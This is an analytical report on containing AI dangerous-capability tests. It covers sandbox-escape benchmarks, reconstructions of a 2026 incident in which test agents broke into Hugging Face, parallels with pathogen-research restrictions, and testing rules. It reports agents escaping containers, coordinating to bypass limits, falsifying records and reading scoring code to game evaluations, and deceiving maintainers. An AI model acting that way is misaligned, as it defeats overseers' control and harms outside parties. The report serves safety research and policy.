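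An independent verifier checks whether a control works. For example, if supervisors approve an action because the agent supposedly cannot reach live systems, the verifier tests whether it can. But the check covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, and staff have to repeat it when the set-up changes.

Silent monitoring records what the agents do and sends the findings to human evaluators through a separate channel. The agents get no feedback, so they have less reason to change their behaviour. Detailed records of risky runs take a lot of storage and reviewing time, and a capable agent may still guess that someone is watching. Silent monitoring also conflicts somewhat with the use of supervisors, because an agent can infer from a blocked action that something is checking it. When an action cannot do harm outside the sandbox, testers have to choose between blocking it and learning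 what the agent would have done next.

Coordinated shutdown stops an agent along with any work it has delegated, scheduled or left running. The order can matter because an agent might have set up a program to start a task if the agent stops sending it signals. The controller then has to disable that task before stopping the agent. Coordinated shutdown depends on complete records of what each agent has started. If the records have gaps, staff may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything.

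Lu offers the design as a proposal and reports no trials of it, so the evidence for nested containment has to come from elsewhere.

### Checking a boundary without predicting the agent

Lu's design relies on solve-verify asymmetry, the idea that checking a particular safety condition can be easier than solving the problem the agent is working on. For example, a network rule that blocks all traffic to the internet does not depend on what the agent is planning, so the people who maintain it can confirm that no traffic gets through even if they are much worse at hacking than the agent.

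Evaluators can check a test environment before they put an agent in it, without forecasting what any model would do. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 small tests that try forbidden or risky operations, such as reading sensitive information, altering protected files or contacting an outside server. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source system for evaluating AI, and largely confirmed that it was ready to run untrusted code, but also found some exposed settings that needed investigation.

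The advantage shrinks once a test needs an opening in the boundary. It is simple to check that nothing gets out, but checking that nothing harmful gets out requires judging what each action means. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews research on controls for coding agents, including a study of 1,709 lists of commands that developers had forbidden their agents to use. Between 69 and 98.6 per cent of the lists failed to block some equivalent of a forbidden command, depending on the kind of workaround.

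Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in automated checks such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps. Across their five models, about 4 per cent of sessions with these checks ended in harm. The figure rose to about 28 per cent when the researchers offered the agents the same harmful action in a different form. Defences that tracked where data came from held up better, with harm in 3 of 62 such sessions.

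A boundary can also pass a check despite a flaw nobody knows about, like the ones OpenAI's agents found in the package server. An air gap is easier to trust partly because there is less to check. Somebody also has to write the rules correctly. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the 39 papers reviewed assumed an honest author and did not address mistakes in the rules. Finally, a person who can open the boundary is part of it, and no network check can determine whether an agent could talk that person into opening it.

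### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

AISI's escape benchmark is the best evidence so far that testers can measure a hazardous ability inside a nested sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark. The inner sandbox is a container, a common and fairly lightweight sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system. The team built a known weakness into each of the 18 tasks and hid a flag outside the container. They told the agent to get out but not which weakness was there. A run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the exact flag.

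The researchers ran each model five times on each task. The larger models reliably exploited the easiest weaknesses, mainly configuration mistakes that also occur in real systems. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Models succeeded more often when the researchers let them work longer, so a failure in a short run did not show that a model lacked the ability.

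Within two months of publication, the team had to revise the paper. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about half of its runs. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because solving a task once in five attempts is easier than solving it every time, and the newer model had a budget 40 times as large. But the public benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is at escaping. AISI keeps some tasks private, partly to protect the integrity of its evaluations.

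The scores probably understate what some models can do. In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to get out, and the researchers counted these runs as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

A model can also score low because it stops trying, even if it could do the task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5, so a prediction based on the older model's score would have been wrong. The researchers could not identify the cause, but GPT-5.2 stopped trying early in 92 per cent of its failed runs. The researchers had used a minimal prompt and had not tried to coax the model, so better elicitation might have changed the result.

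The benchmark measures escape from the container, not from the virtual machine around it. During development, models found four unintended ways out of the container, at least two of which came from mistakes in setting up the virtual machine. The team fixed them, but even experts building a test of escape had left these gaps. The agents could also connect to the internet. The virtual machine protects AISI's computers from an agent that escapes the container, but it would not by itself protect an outside website from an agent that used this connection.

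Marchand and colleagues warn that the scores do not measure the chance of an agent breaking into a well-defended system in real use. The agents were not monitored, and security researchers had already documented all the weaknesses. The results show that an ordinary container is not enough to hold a capable agent, and it was useful to learn this without an accident.

### Rebuilding the Hugging Face incident in closed settings

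Two research groups later rebuilt parts of the July break-in without connecting any agent to the real Hugging Face. Slocum and colleagues built one environment for each of their four kinds of misbehaviour and tested nine publicly available models, with 64 runs per model in each environment. The table describes each task and the main results.

| Behaviour in the original incident | Task in the closed version | What the agents did |
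|---|---|---|
| Leaving files on a shared server while trying to get online | Complete a spreadsheet of blood tests using online files that the agent cannot open | GLM 5.2 tried to get past the network limits in all 64 runs and left files on the server in 7 |
| Asking other agents for help | Analyse a protein file that is missing | Few asked, until the researchers added a line saying that the model had been trained to collaborate |
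| Sharing solutions and ways past the limits | Solve an impossible hacking exercise, with other agents' notes on a message board | GLM 5.2 considered the other agents in 2 per cent of runs; GLM 5.3 did so in 92 per cent and often shared its methods |
| Using shared methods to reach an outside system | Solve an impossible exercise whose answer is on a simulated Hugging Face | Nearly all tried to cheat |

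In the spreadsheet task, GLM 5.2 expressed reservations about making up the missing data in 47 runs but about hacking in only two, and it went ahead with the hack both times. A test for invented data alone would have made the model seem quite scrupulous.

The agents also tried things that the researchers had not meant to make possible, including breaking out of the sandbox in the last task. In the protein task, some agents exploited a flaw in the researchers' commercial sandbox service, obtained the test's source code and read how it would score them. They concluded that asking another agent for help, the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure, would earn a better score, and they changed their behaviour accordingly. The researchers excluded the runs in which agents had read the code.

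So the closed version was not completely closed, even though the researchers knew exactly what had happened in July. The episode also damaged the measurement, because once an agent has read the scoring code, its behavior no longer shows what it would otherwise do. Singh and colleagues treat this corruption of the test apparatus as a separate threat from harm to outsiders.

Wang and colleagues focused on how the agents first began to cooperate. They placed 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 on an offline network and gave half of them a task they could not finish, because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. A line in the configuration listed a message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one, the first after about a minute. When the same line listed a read-only server instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

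In another run, with 100 agents, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board anyway. This suggests that an instruction is a weak substitute for removing the shared service. This run also included a sentence about scoring that the first one lacked, so comparing the two doesn't show that the rule made things worse. No agent shared a key in the experiment, because none of the agents that held one opened the board.

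The two studies reproduced the misbehaviour much better than the break-in. Slocum and colleagues used one real agent at a time, with a program playing the others, and gave it a simpler path to the answer than OpenAI's agents had. Wang and colleagues did not attempt the escape because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that they could not rebuild offline. Their larger project reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of its 108 reconstructions, but three of the failures were incidents in which an agent had escaped an evaluation, and nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave an agent a reason to look for an outside machine.

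Outside researchers also have to work with the public versions of models. Safeguards against hacking kept Slocum and colleagues from running GPT-5.6 Sol on the last two tasks, and they never had access to the research prototype that made up most of the agents in July. Their agents also often suspected that they were being tested, usually on whether they would invent data. GLM 5.3 occasionally left warnings for other agents that the environment looked simulated. The researchers doubt that this suspicion explains the cheating, and OpenAI's agents had also known that they were in a test.

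These rates are specific to the settings tested. In Wang and colleagues' project, differences between the reconstructed incidents explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm, compared with only 2 per cent for differences between the models. A closed test can show that a model will do something under certain conditions, but a small change to those conditions may give a very different rate.

Both groups also had the benefit of hindsight. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they succeeded by hand only because they knew what they were looking for, and that standard alignment tests did not measure most of these behaviours. They then gave an AI model general descriptions of the misbehaviour and had it invent scenarios and simulate the environments. It brought out all four kinds, though requests for help took far more attempts than the others. Letting it learn from earlier attempts cut the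 computing needed to bring out that behaviour by a factor of 2.2. This approach is promising for finding rare behaviour without a live network, but somebody still had to supply the descriptions.

### What a closed test can answer

Closed tests can answer most questions about what a model can do. Testers can find out whether a model can exploit known weaknesses, take over a simulated company, install a copy of itself on another computer in the same room, or cooperate with other agents. They can also check the boundary itself. Raftari adds that testers can directly measure whether a model recognises a real target and stops. Anthropic did much of this by replaying its own incidents, without touching anyone's system.

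When a model succeeds in a contained test, the developer often has enough evidence to act. A developer whose model has taken over a realistic simulated network can strengthen the safeguards without first letting it attack a real one. A model's failure is much less conclusive, so the pressure for open tests comes mainly from people who want evidence that a model is safe.

Some questions seem to need real opponents, but those opponents could agree to take part. A closed network cannot show whether a copied model would survive while a hosting company tried to remove it, or whether an agent could pass a bank's identity checks. A cloud provider could set aside part of its network for a replication test and have staff search for the copies. A company could agree to be the target of an attack, as companies already do with human testers. Such tests would take longer to arrange than giving an agent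 the open internet and would still need an outer boundary, but everyone taking part would know about the test.

A closed test can still miss behaviour towards strangers that nobody has thought to simulate. AISI's experts had not expected an agent to try to deceive a software maintainer, and a closed test would have revealed this only if someone had included a software project with people running it. Surprises of this kind are more likely in an open setting. However, Slocum and colleagues saw surprising behaviour from their agents in a closed setting, and developers can also look for unexpected behaviour in records of ordinary use, where the model has its safeguards. It seems reasonable to try both closed tests and usage records before giving a model with reduced safeguards access to the open internet.

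## Whether one risky test makes the next easier to accept

The 2023 argument over ARC's GPT-4 test was partly about the precedent it would set. A critic called the test a "terrible precedent" because somebody might run it on a dangerous successor such as GPT-6. A defender called it a "great precedent" for testing models before release, and was sure ARC would improve its security as models became more dangerous.

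Both positions could be right, because the critic was predicting how people would test later models and the defender was talking about whether they would test them at all. Laboratories could start testing every model before release and also become careless about how they do it.

### How one test can influence later ones

People can grow used to a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, but as the shuttle came back safely each time, they gradually came to accept some damage as normal.

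If the same thing happens in AI testing, precautions are likely to stay the same or loosen while models get stronger, and staff are likely to start treating warning signs as routine. It will probably also be hard to find a moment when anybody decided to accept more risk.

Later testers can also cite an earlier test as a reason to allow their own. This could influence people who know the earlier test only from a published account, and they may miss some of its precautions. Anyone who copied the GPT-4 test from OpenAI's footnote, for example, would have left out its main safeguard, the researcher who ran the model's commands. If citing earlier tests makes new ones easier to accept, papers and requests for approval will probably cite them, and the new tests will probably go a step further than the ones they cite.

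The defender hoped instead for a norm that developers test for dangerous abilities before they release a model. ARC's team wanted this too. Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that models were not yet capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly and somebody should monitor it consistently. If developers have adopted this norm, more of them should be testing more models and letting outsiders check the results. The norm would not necessarily make each test safer, and more tests could lead to more accidents.

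### Testing in 2023 and in 2026

The table compares the early work of ARC and METR with the tests that went wrong in 2026.

| | ARC and METR, 2023 | Tests that went wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human approval** | A researcher ran the model's commands or reviewed actions that affected the outside world | Nobody approved individual actions |
| **Network access** | Real servers and websites, under a person's supervision | Open access at AISI; no direct access intended at OpenAI or in Irregular's tests, but agents reached the internet in both |
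| **Safeguards** | Overseers overrode the model's refusals by hand | OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their classifiers |
| **Number of runs** | 48 in METR's study of twelve tasks | 122 at AISI; tens of thousands of agents at once at OpenAI |
| **Effects on third parties** | A model deceived one hired worker | Agents broke into Hugging Face and several other companies, and tried to deceive software maintainers |

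The loss of human approval and the harm to outsiders are roughly what the critic feared. But testers were already removing safeguards in 2023, and the intended rules on network access had mostly become stricter by 2026. ARC used live websites on purpose, whereas OpenAI and Irregular meant to keep their agents off the internet. OpenAI and Irregular had replaced human approval with a technical barrier that failed or turned out to be missing. This looks more like misplaced trust in the barrier than growing tolerance for internet access.

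The comparison is also unfair because it sets one early team's ordinary practice against a selection of accidents from 2026. All of AISI's other evaluations had detailed network controls. METR's initial scan of its own tests also found no hacking of third parties, and that limited evidence supports the defender's confidence in the team itself.

AISI's accident fits Vaughan's account best. The old permission for open internet access stayed in place as the models became more capable, so the risk grew without the staff deciding to increase it.

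OpenAI's accident only partly fits Vaughan's idea of "normalization of deviance". The advice in June to let a run continue after a port scan does resemble engineers accepting a damaged seal. But the leaders who dealt with July's server outage did not know about the agents' message board, and people cannot get used to a risk they do not know about. Vaughan's concept of "structural secrecy", the way divided work keeps information from the people who make decisions, describes early July better.

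There is less evidence that citing an earlier test makes the next one easier to accept. The Fudan researchers cited OpenAI's and Google's replication tests, but only to argue for the fuller, unsupervised test they ran themselves. This is the kind of escalation the critic had in mind, though it took place on computers the researchers controlled. ARC's influence on the cyber evaluations that caused the harm in 2026 is harder to see, because those evaluations developed from capture-the-flag contests, which human hackers played long before GPT-4 existed.

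The norm of testing has clearly grown. By December 2025, METR had published an updated list of the elements that AI companies' safety policies shared, including commitments to evaluate models for severe risks. It also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. ARC had nothing like this access in 2023. Its early test probably helped by giving developers an example to follow. But governments and the companies' own staff also wanted testing, so it is hard to say how much of the norm began with ARC.

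### Scale and competition

Testing might have changed in much the same way if ARC had never tested GPT-4. Human approval of each action, for instance, would probably have disappeared once companies wanted results from thousands of runs.

More runs also mean more accidents, even if each run is as safe as before. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, METR's 48 runs in 2023 would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including a break-in, so the lack of break-ins that year is very weak evidence that testers were more careful then.

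The same arithmetic shows that those early runs were weak evidence of safety. If all 48 went without incident, and we treat them as independent, the true accident rate could still have been as high as about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That gave testers no good basis for expecting 10,000 similar runs to go equally well, and stronger models would add further uncertainty.

AISI's accident is hard to explain by the number of runs. At the rate of unsanctioned action in AISI's test, METR's 48 runs would have produced about four cases. Commercial competition also explains little here, because AISI has no model to sell.

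Competition probably mattered more at Irregular, which worked to very short deadlines, and at OpenAI, which needed its results before a release. But this explanation overlaps with Vaughan's, because pressure to keep to NASA's launch schedule helped make damaged seals seem acceptable.

One way to distinguish competition from habit is to ask whether anyone reconsidered the risk. Competition is the better explanation if staff weighed the risk and went ahead because of a deadline, and habit is the better explanation if nobody weighed it. AISI has more or less admitted that it acted out of habit. For OpenAI, we would need independent evidence of what its leaders discussed before they restarted the evaluations.

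### The restart in July and the pauses that followed

The best single piece of evidence for the critic is that OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, despite the warnings since May.

On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI paused work, AISI stopped immediately, and developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases by October. Testers who no longer cared about such events are unlikely to have stopped work or searched millions of old transcripts for more of them. Some disclosures came late, though, including Google's.

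These two sides don't cancel out, because the restart came before OpenAI knew that its agents had harmed an outsider and most of the pauses came afterwards. Vaughan's account would lead us to expect that order. NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months after the Challenger accident and redesigned the seals. It later grew used to pieces of foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, and in 2003 foam damage led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The Columbia investigators drew on Vaughan's work. The summer's pauses therefore show that an accident gets people's attention, but not how long the attention will last.

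OpenAI's September pause is better evidence against the critic. The company paused because an agent had used a public chatbot, a minor breach compared with July's, whereas in June it had let a run continue after a port scan. By September, however, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, so a similar warning will be a harder test when there is less scrutiny.

### Restrictions on pathogen research since 2011

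A few years of AI testing provide little evidence about whether one risky test makes the next easier to accept. Biologists have argued for far longer about risky experiments and what they might lead to.

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to find genetic markers that would warn health authorities if the virus was becoming able to spread that way. To find them, the laboratories altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of humans in flu studies.

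A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the dispute revealed that the United States had no general policy on experiments that could create a pandemic virus.

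The ferret experiments had a precedent in the 2005 reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, a newsletter critical of such research, recalls that the controversy over the 1918 work "blew over", while the one over the ferret experiments did not. The later experiments met far more resistance, so accepting one risky experiment does not always make the next easier to accept. Wain-Hobson partly credits journalists for the resistance, because they reported the ferret experiments before many scientists had objected.

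In January 2012, a group of 39 influenza researchers, including both papers' lead authors, agreed to a voluntary 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. It lasted a year. The researchers ended it themselves after three leading members of the group argued that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries".

The next restriction followed a series of accidents in 2014. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild influenza strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but that October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 18 projects, but seven later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

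The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended its pause in December 2017 by adopting a review process. Officials above the funding agency had to approve any project expected to create an enhanced virus that was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. In seven years they reviewed only four proposals. They approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of another and rejected one. Epstein reports that this low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

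A 2024 policy widened the definition to include moderately severe diseases and removed automatic exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance. Institutions prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

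The executive order also halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order's enforcement terms would discourage the subjective interpretations that researchers had used to avoid oversight. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, said it would accept no requests for exceptions (NIH notice, June 2025). It suspended more than 40 awards, and a senior official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards, including basic studies of the bacterium.

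The government missed its deadline for a replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new US government policy requires researchers who discover that their work may count as dangerous gain-of-function research to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The earlier suspensions continue until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new review body. The departments have until January 2027 to finish the guidance.

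The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, thought the possible results of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", in a news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

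### What the restrictions changed

The restrictions changed who makes the decision. Before 2012, a laboratory and its funding agency could approve an experiment like the ferret studies between themselves. The decision then moved to senior officials and, under the 2026 policy, towards an independent body that advises the agency. Restrictions can evidently set precedents too, since each framework drew on the one before. According to Epstein, the rules that HHS wrote in 2013 for H5N1 research gave the later review policies their basic structure: a definition of the work that needs review, a set of conditions it must meet, and a decision above the level of the funding agency.

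They were much less successful at covering the right experiments. The 2017 framework applied to fewer than one project a year, while the 2025 order stopped a good deal of tuberculosis research. Part of the trouble was that people used the term "gain-of-function" to mean different things. In a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, of having funded such research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Epstein points out that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required the special review. A rule against replication tests could easily cause the same confusion.

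Researchers also objected to rules about what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because they could not know the result before doing the work. People make the same complaint about grading an AI model before testing it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have gone ahead. This seems right for both fields, although reviewers then have to make a difficult forecast.

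Nobody can say with much confidence whether the restrictions prevented a disaster, and the benefits lost because of them are also still in dispute. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence in *High Risk Research* (2026). None of its written sources identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research. Of the eight experts it interviewed, one was convinced that COVID-19 had come from it, and another considered a laboratory accident possible. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses.

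Some people worried about AI have suggested campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research, partly as practice for banning dangerous AI. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* discusses this idea. The practice would probably be slow, since in the United States more than fourteen years passed between the first moratorium and the funding ban of July 2026, which does not cover privately funded research.

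### Where the comparison fails

The ferret experiments produced viruses that had not existed before. HHS's 2013 rules addressed this by allowing researchers to create an enhanced virus only if it could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition in the rules. If a virus would never have appeared in nature, an escape from the laboratory is the main way it could hurt anyone, and studying it does little to prepare for a real outbreak. Later rules also allowed for pandemics from other credible sources, and the 2024 policy dropped the principle.

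Unlike experiments that create viruses, most dangerous-capability tests don't create the potential hazard. The model still exists if testers cancel the test. This difference favours the defenders of testing, and it means that past restrictions on creating viruses can't settle whether to restrict the testing of models.

The principle is still useful for sorting AI tests. A test of a model that is about to be released to the public would easily satisfy a similar principle, because the danger will exist whether or not anyone runs the test. It would be harder to justify training a model to misbehave, or giving a research prototype that nobody plans to release a chance to attack real systems, because the testers would have to show that somebody else was likely to build something similar soon. This may often be true in AI, so the condition would probably rule out less than it did in biology.

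Testing an existing model can also create a new danger. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs did so by letting more than a thousand agents work together.

Governments also have less leverage over AI testing than over pathogen research. The US government funds a lot of pathogen research and can restrict it by withholding money, but AI companies mostly fund their own tests. A funding ban would hardly affect them, so a binding restriction would need another legal basis from the start.

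Finally, AI models change much faster than the viruses in this dispute. HHS's funding pause lasted a little over three years, and influenza raised much the same questions afterwards as before. If governments had stopped all replication and escape tests for that long when OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause would have ended in about May 2026. Testers who hadn't practised on weaker agents would then have had to contain ones capable of breaking into Hugging Face. A pause limited to tests on live networks would have avoided this problem, because testers could have practised on closed networks in the meantime.

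## Laws, official guidance and company rules

Lawmakers have so far done more to make AI companies test their models than to make them test safely. These aims can conflict, because switching off safeguards and giving agents plenty of time can help a developer find dangerous abilities but also put outsiders at greater risk. The European Union and California already put some legal pressure on developers to test. Most of the rules on containing those tests are voluntary guidance or policies that companies wrote for themselves after the accidents of July 2026.

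### Duties to test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The rule normally applies to a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's preamble lists models making copies of themselves as a risk, but no article requires a replication test.

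The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

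A developer could probably keep these promises by running separate tasks on a closed network. But the promise about elicitation is a good reason to test with reduced safeguards, and the code has much less on containing a model during such tests. Its security measures mainly protect the weights from theft, including by the model itself.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trials of a product for its intended purpose, which does not seem to describe a cyber evaluation that reaches the internet by accident. The Act may therefore not have applied at all to OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release.

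California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and manage the dangers of using a model internally. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, developers still choose their own tests, and a company that writes a vague framework makes few commitments that the state can enforce.

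SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but defines the term narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July to try to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts.

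At the federal level, testing before release is voluntary. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold (2026) reported that the three companies had agreed to share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reported that developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. The government therefore runs some risky tests itself, in addition to advising companies on them.

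In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, calling the change a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. But thirty days gives government testers little time to prepare strong containment for an unfamiliar model and then find out what it can do.

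The order bars officials from using it to make such clearance mandatory, yet by July the administration had blocked releases by OpenAI and Anthropic on national security grounds.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The most detailed American guidance on how to test AI safely came out on 16 October 2026. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and CAISI led the work. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order told agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI is now called CAISSI for the same reason.

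The agencies wanted to cover events that ordinary cybersecurity rules, which deal with attacks on computer systems, describe badly. In a control incident, the AI system itself breaches its operator's limits, whether written or implicit. National Law Review lists examples from the document that don't involve hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

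An action counts as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it, so an agent that obeys malicious commands hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident, whatever damage it does. The definition is unclear when one agent instructs another. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Someone could argue that the second agent was the attacker and the first was only following instructions. The definition should surely be read as counting all of an operator's agents together, because otherwise the agents in a large enough group could excuse one another's actions.

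Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs, use single-use infrastructure where possible, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. OpenAI's shared package server was the opposite. The agencies single out copying a model's weights and running a model where nobody is monitoring it, both of which are steps in replication.

They also tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic and Irregular had assumed that a sandbox was offline because it was meant to be.

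**Monitoring and shutdown.** Operators should watch what the agent does and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be. Agents should not be able to alter the monitors or their records. Operators need a policy for stopping agents when something unintended happens, when a monitor fails or when somebody tampers with one. They should then pause similar agents and keep the evidence. In early July, OpenAI staff accidentally destroyed evidence when they rebuilt the package server, which erased the message board that would have explained the outage.

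Investigators should have people verify the main facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Doing so would have caught a weakness in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which relied on one of the two models involved to read the transcripts.

Senior leaders have to be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a run starts or resumes, although one assessment can cover several runs. Before restarting after an incident, operators should also confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should record the risk they have decided to accept.

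OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have had trouble passing such a check, but a replay tests only the incident that staff think happened. OpenAI's leaders thought the problem was a software flaw, so they could have replayed the attack on the server, watched the new controls stop it, and restarted without learning that the agents were communicating with one another.

After an incident in training, operators also need a way to recover without rewarding the bad behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

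Operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. In July, that would have included the Modal customer whose program the agents used as a base. The agencies also ask companies to go beyond their legal obligations by sharing details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and an NSA centre, and by telling the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

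None of this is compulsory. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance to companies on AI testing environments is also voluntary. But in the National Law Review article, a lawyer in the field predicts that the American practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, a company that ignores the practices may find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

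NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and is considering a separate part for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic began reviewing its old evaluation records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. When it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations.

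The halt did not cover everyone who had Anthropic's models. On 25 July, agents in AISI's evaluation began to take unsanctioned actions on the real internet, and Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. A company can quickly pause its own tests, but outsiders remain exposed to the same model unless the company can also pause tests run by others.

Before July, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its terms for restarting added several more, and every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to them. By default, the sandbox connects only to the model, and the organisation checks this before each evaluation. The connection's access keys stay outside the sandbox.

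The prompt has to list the permitted targets and actions, and it has to phrase limits as instructions rather than facts. If somebody has left the sandbox online, "You should not access the internet" still gives the model a clear rule to follow. Telling the model that it has no internet access would be false in that case, and may lead it to believe that the real companies it finds are part of the simulation.

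Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed under a new monitor, which staff had adapted to avoid teaching the model to evade it. Some environments still needed human review.

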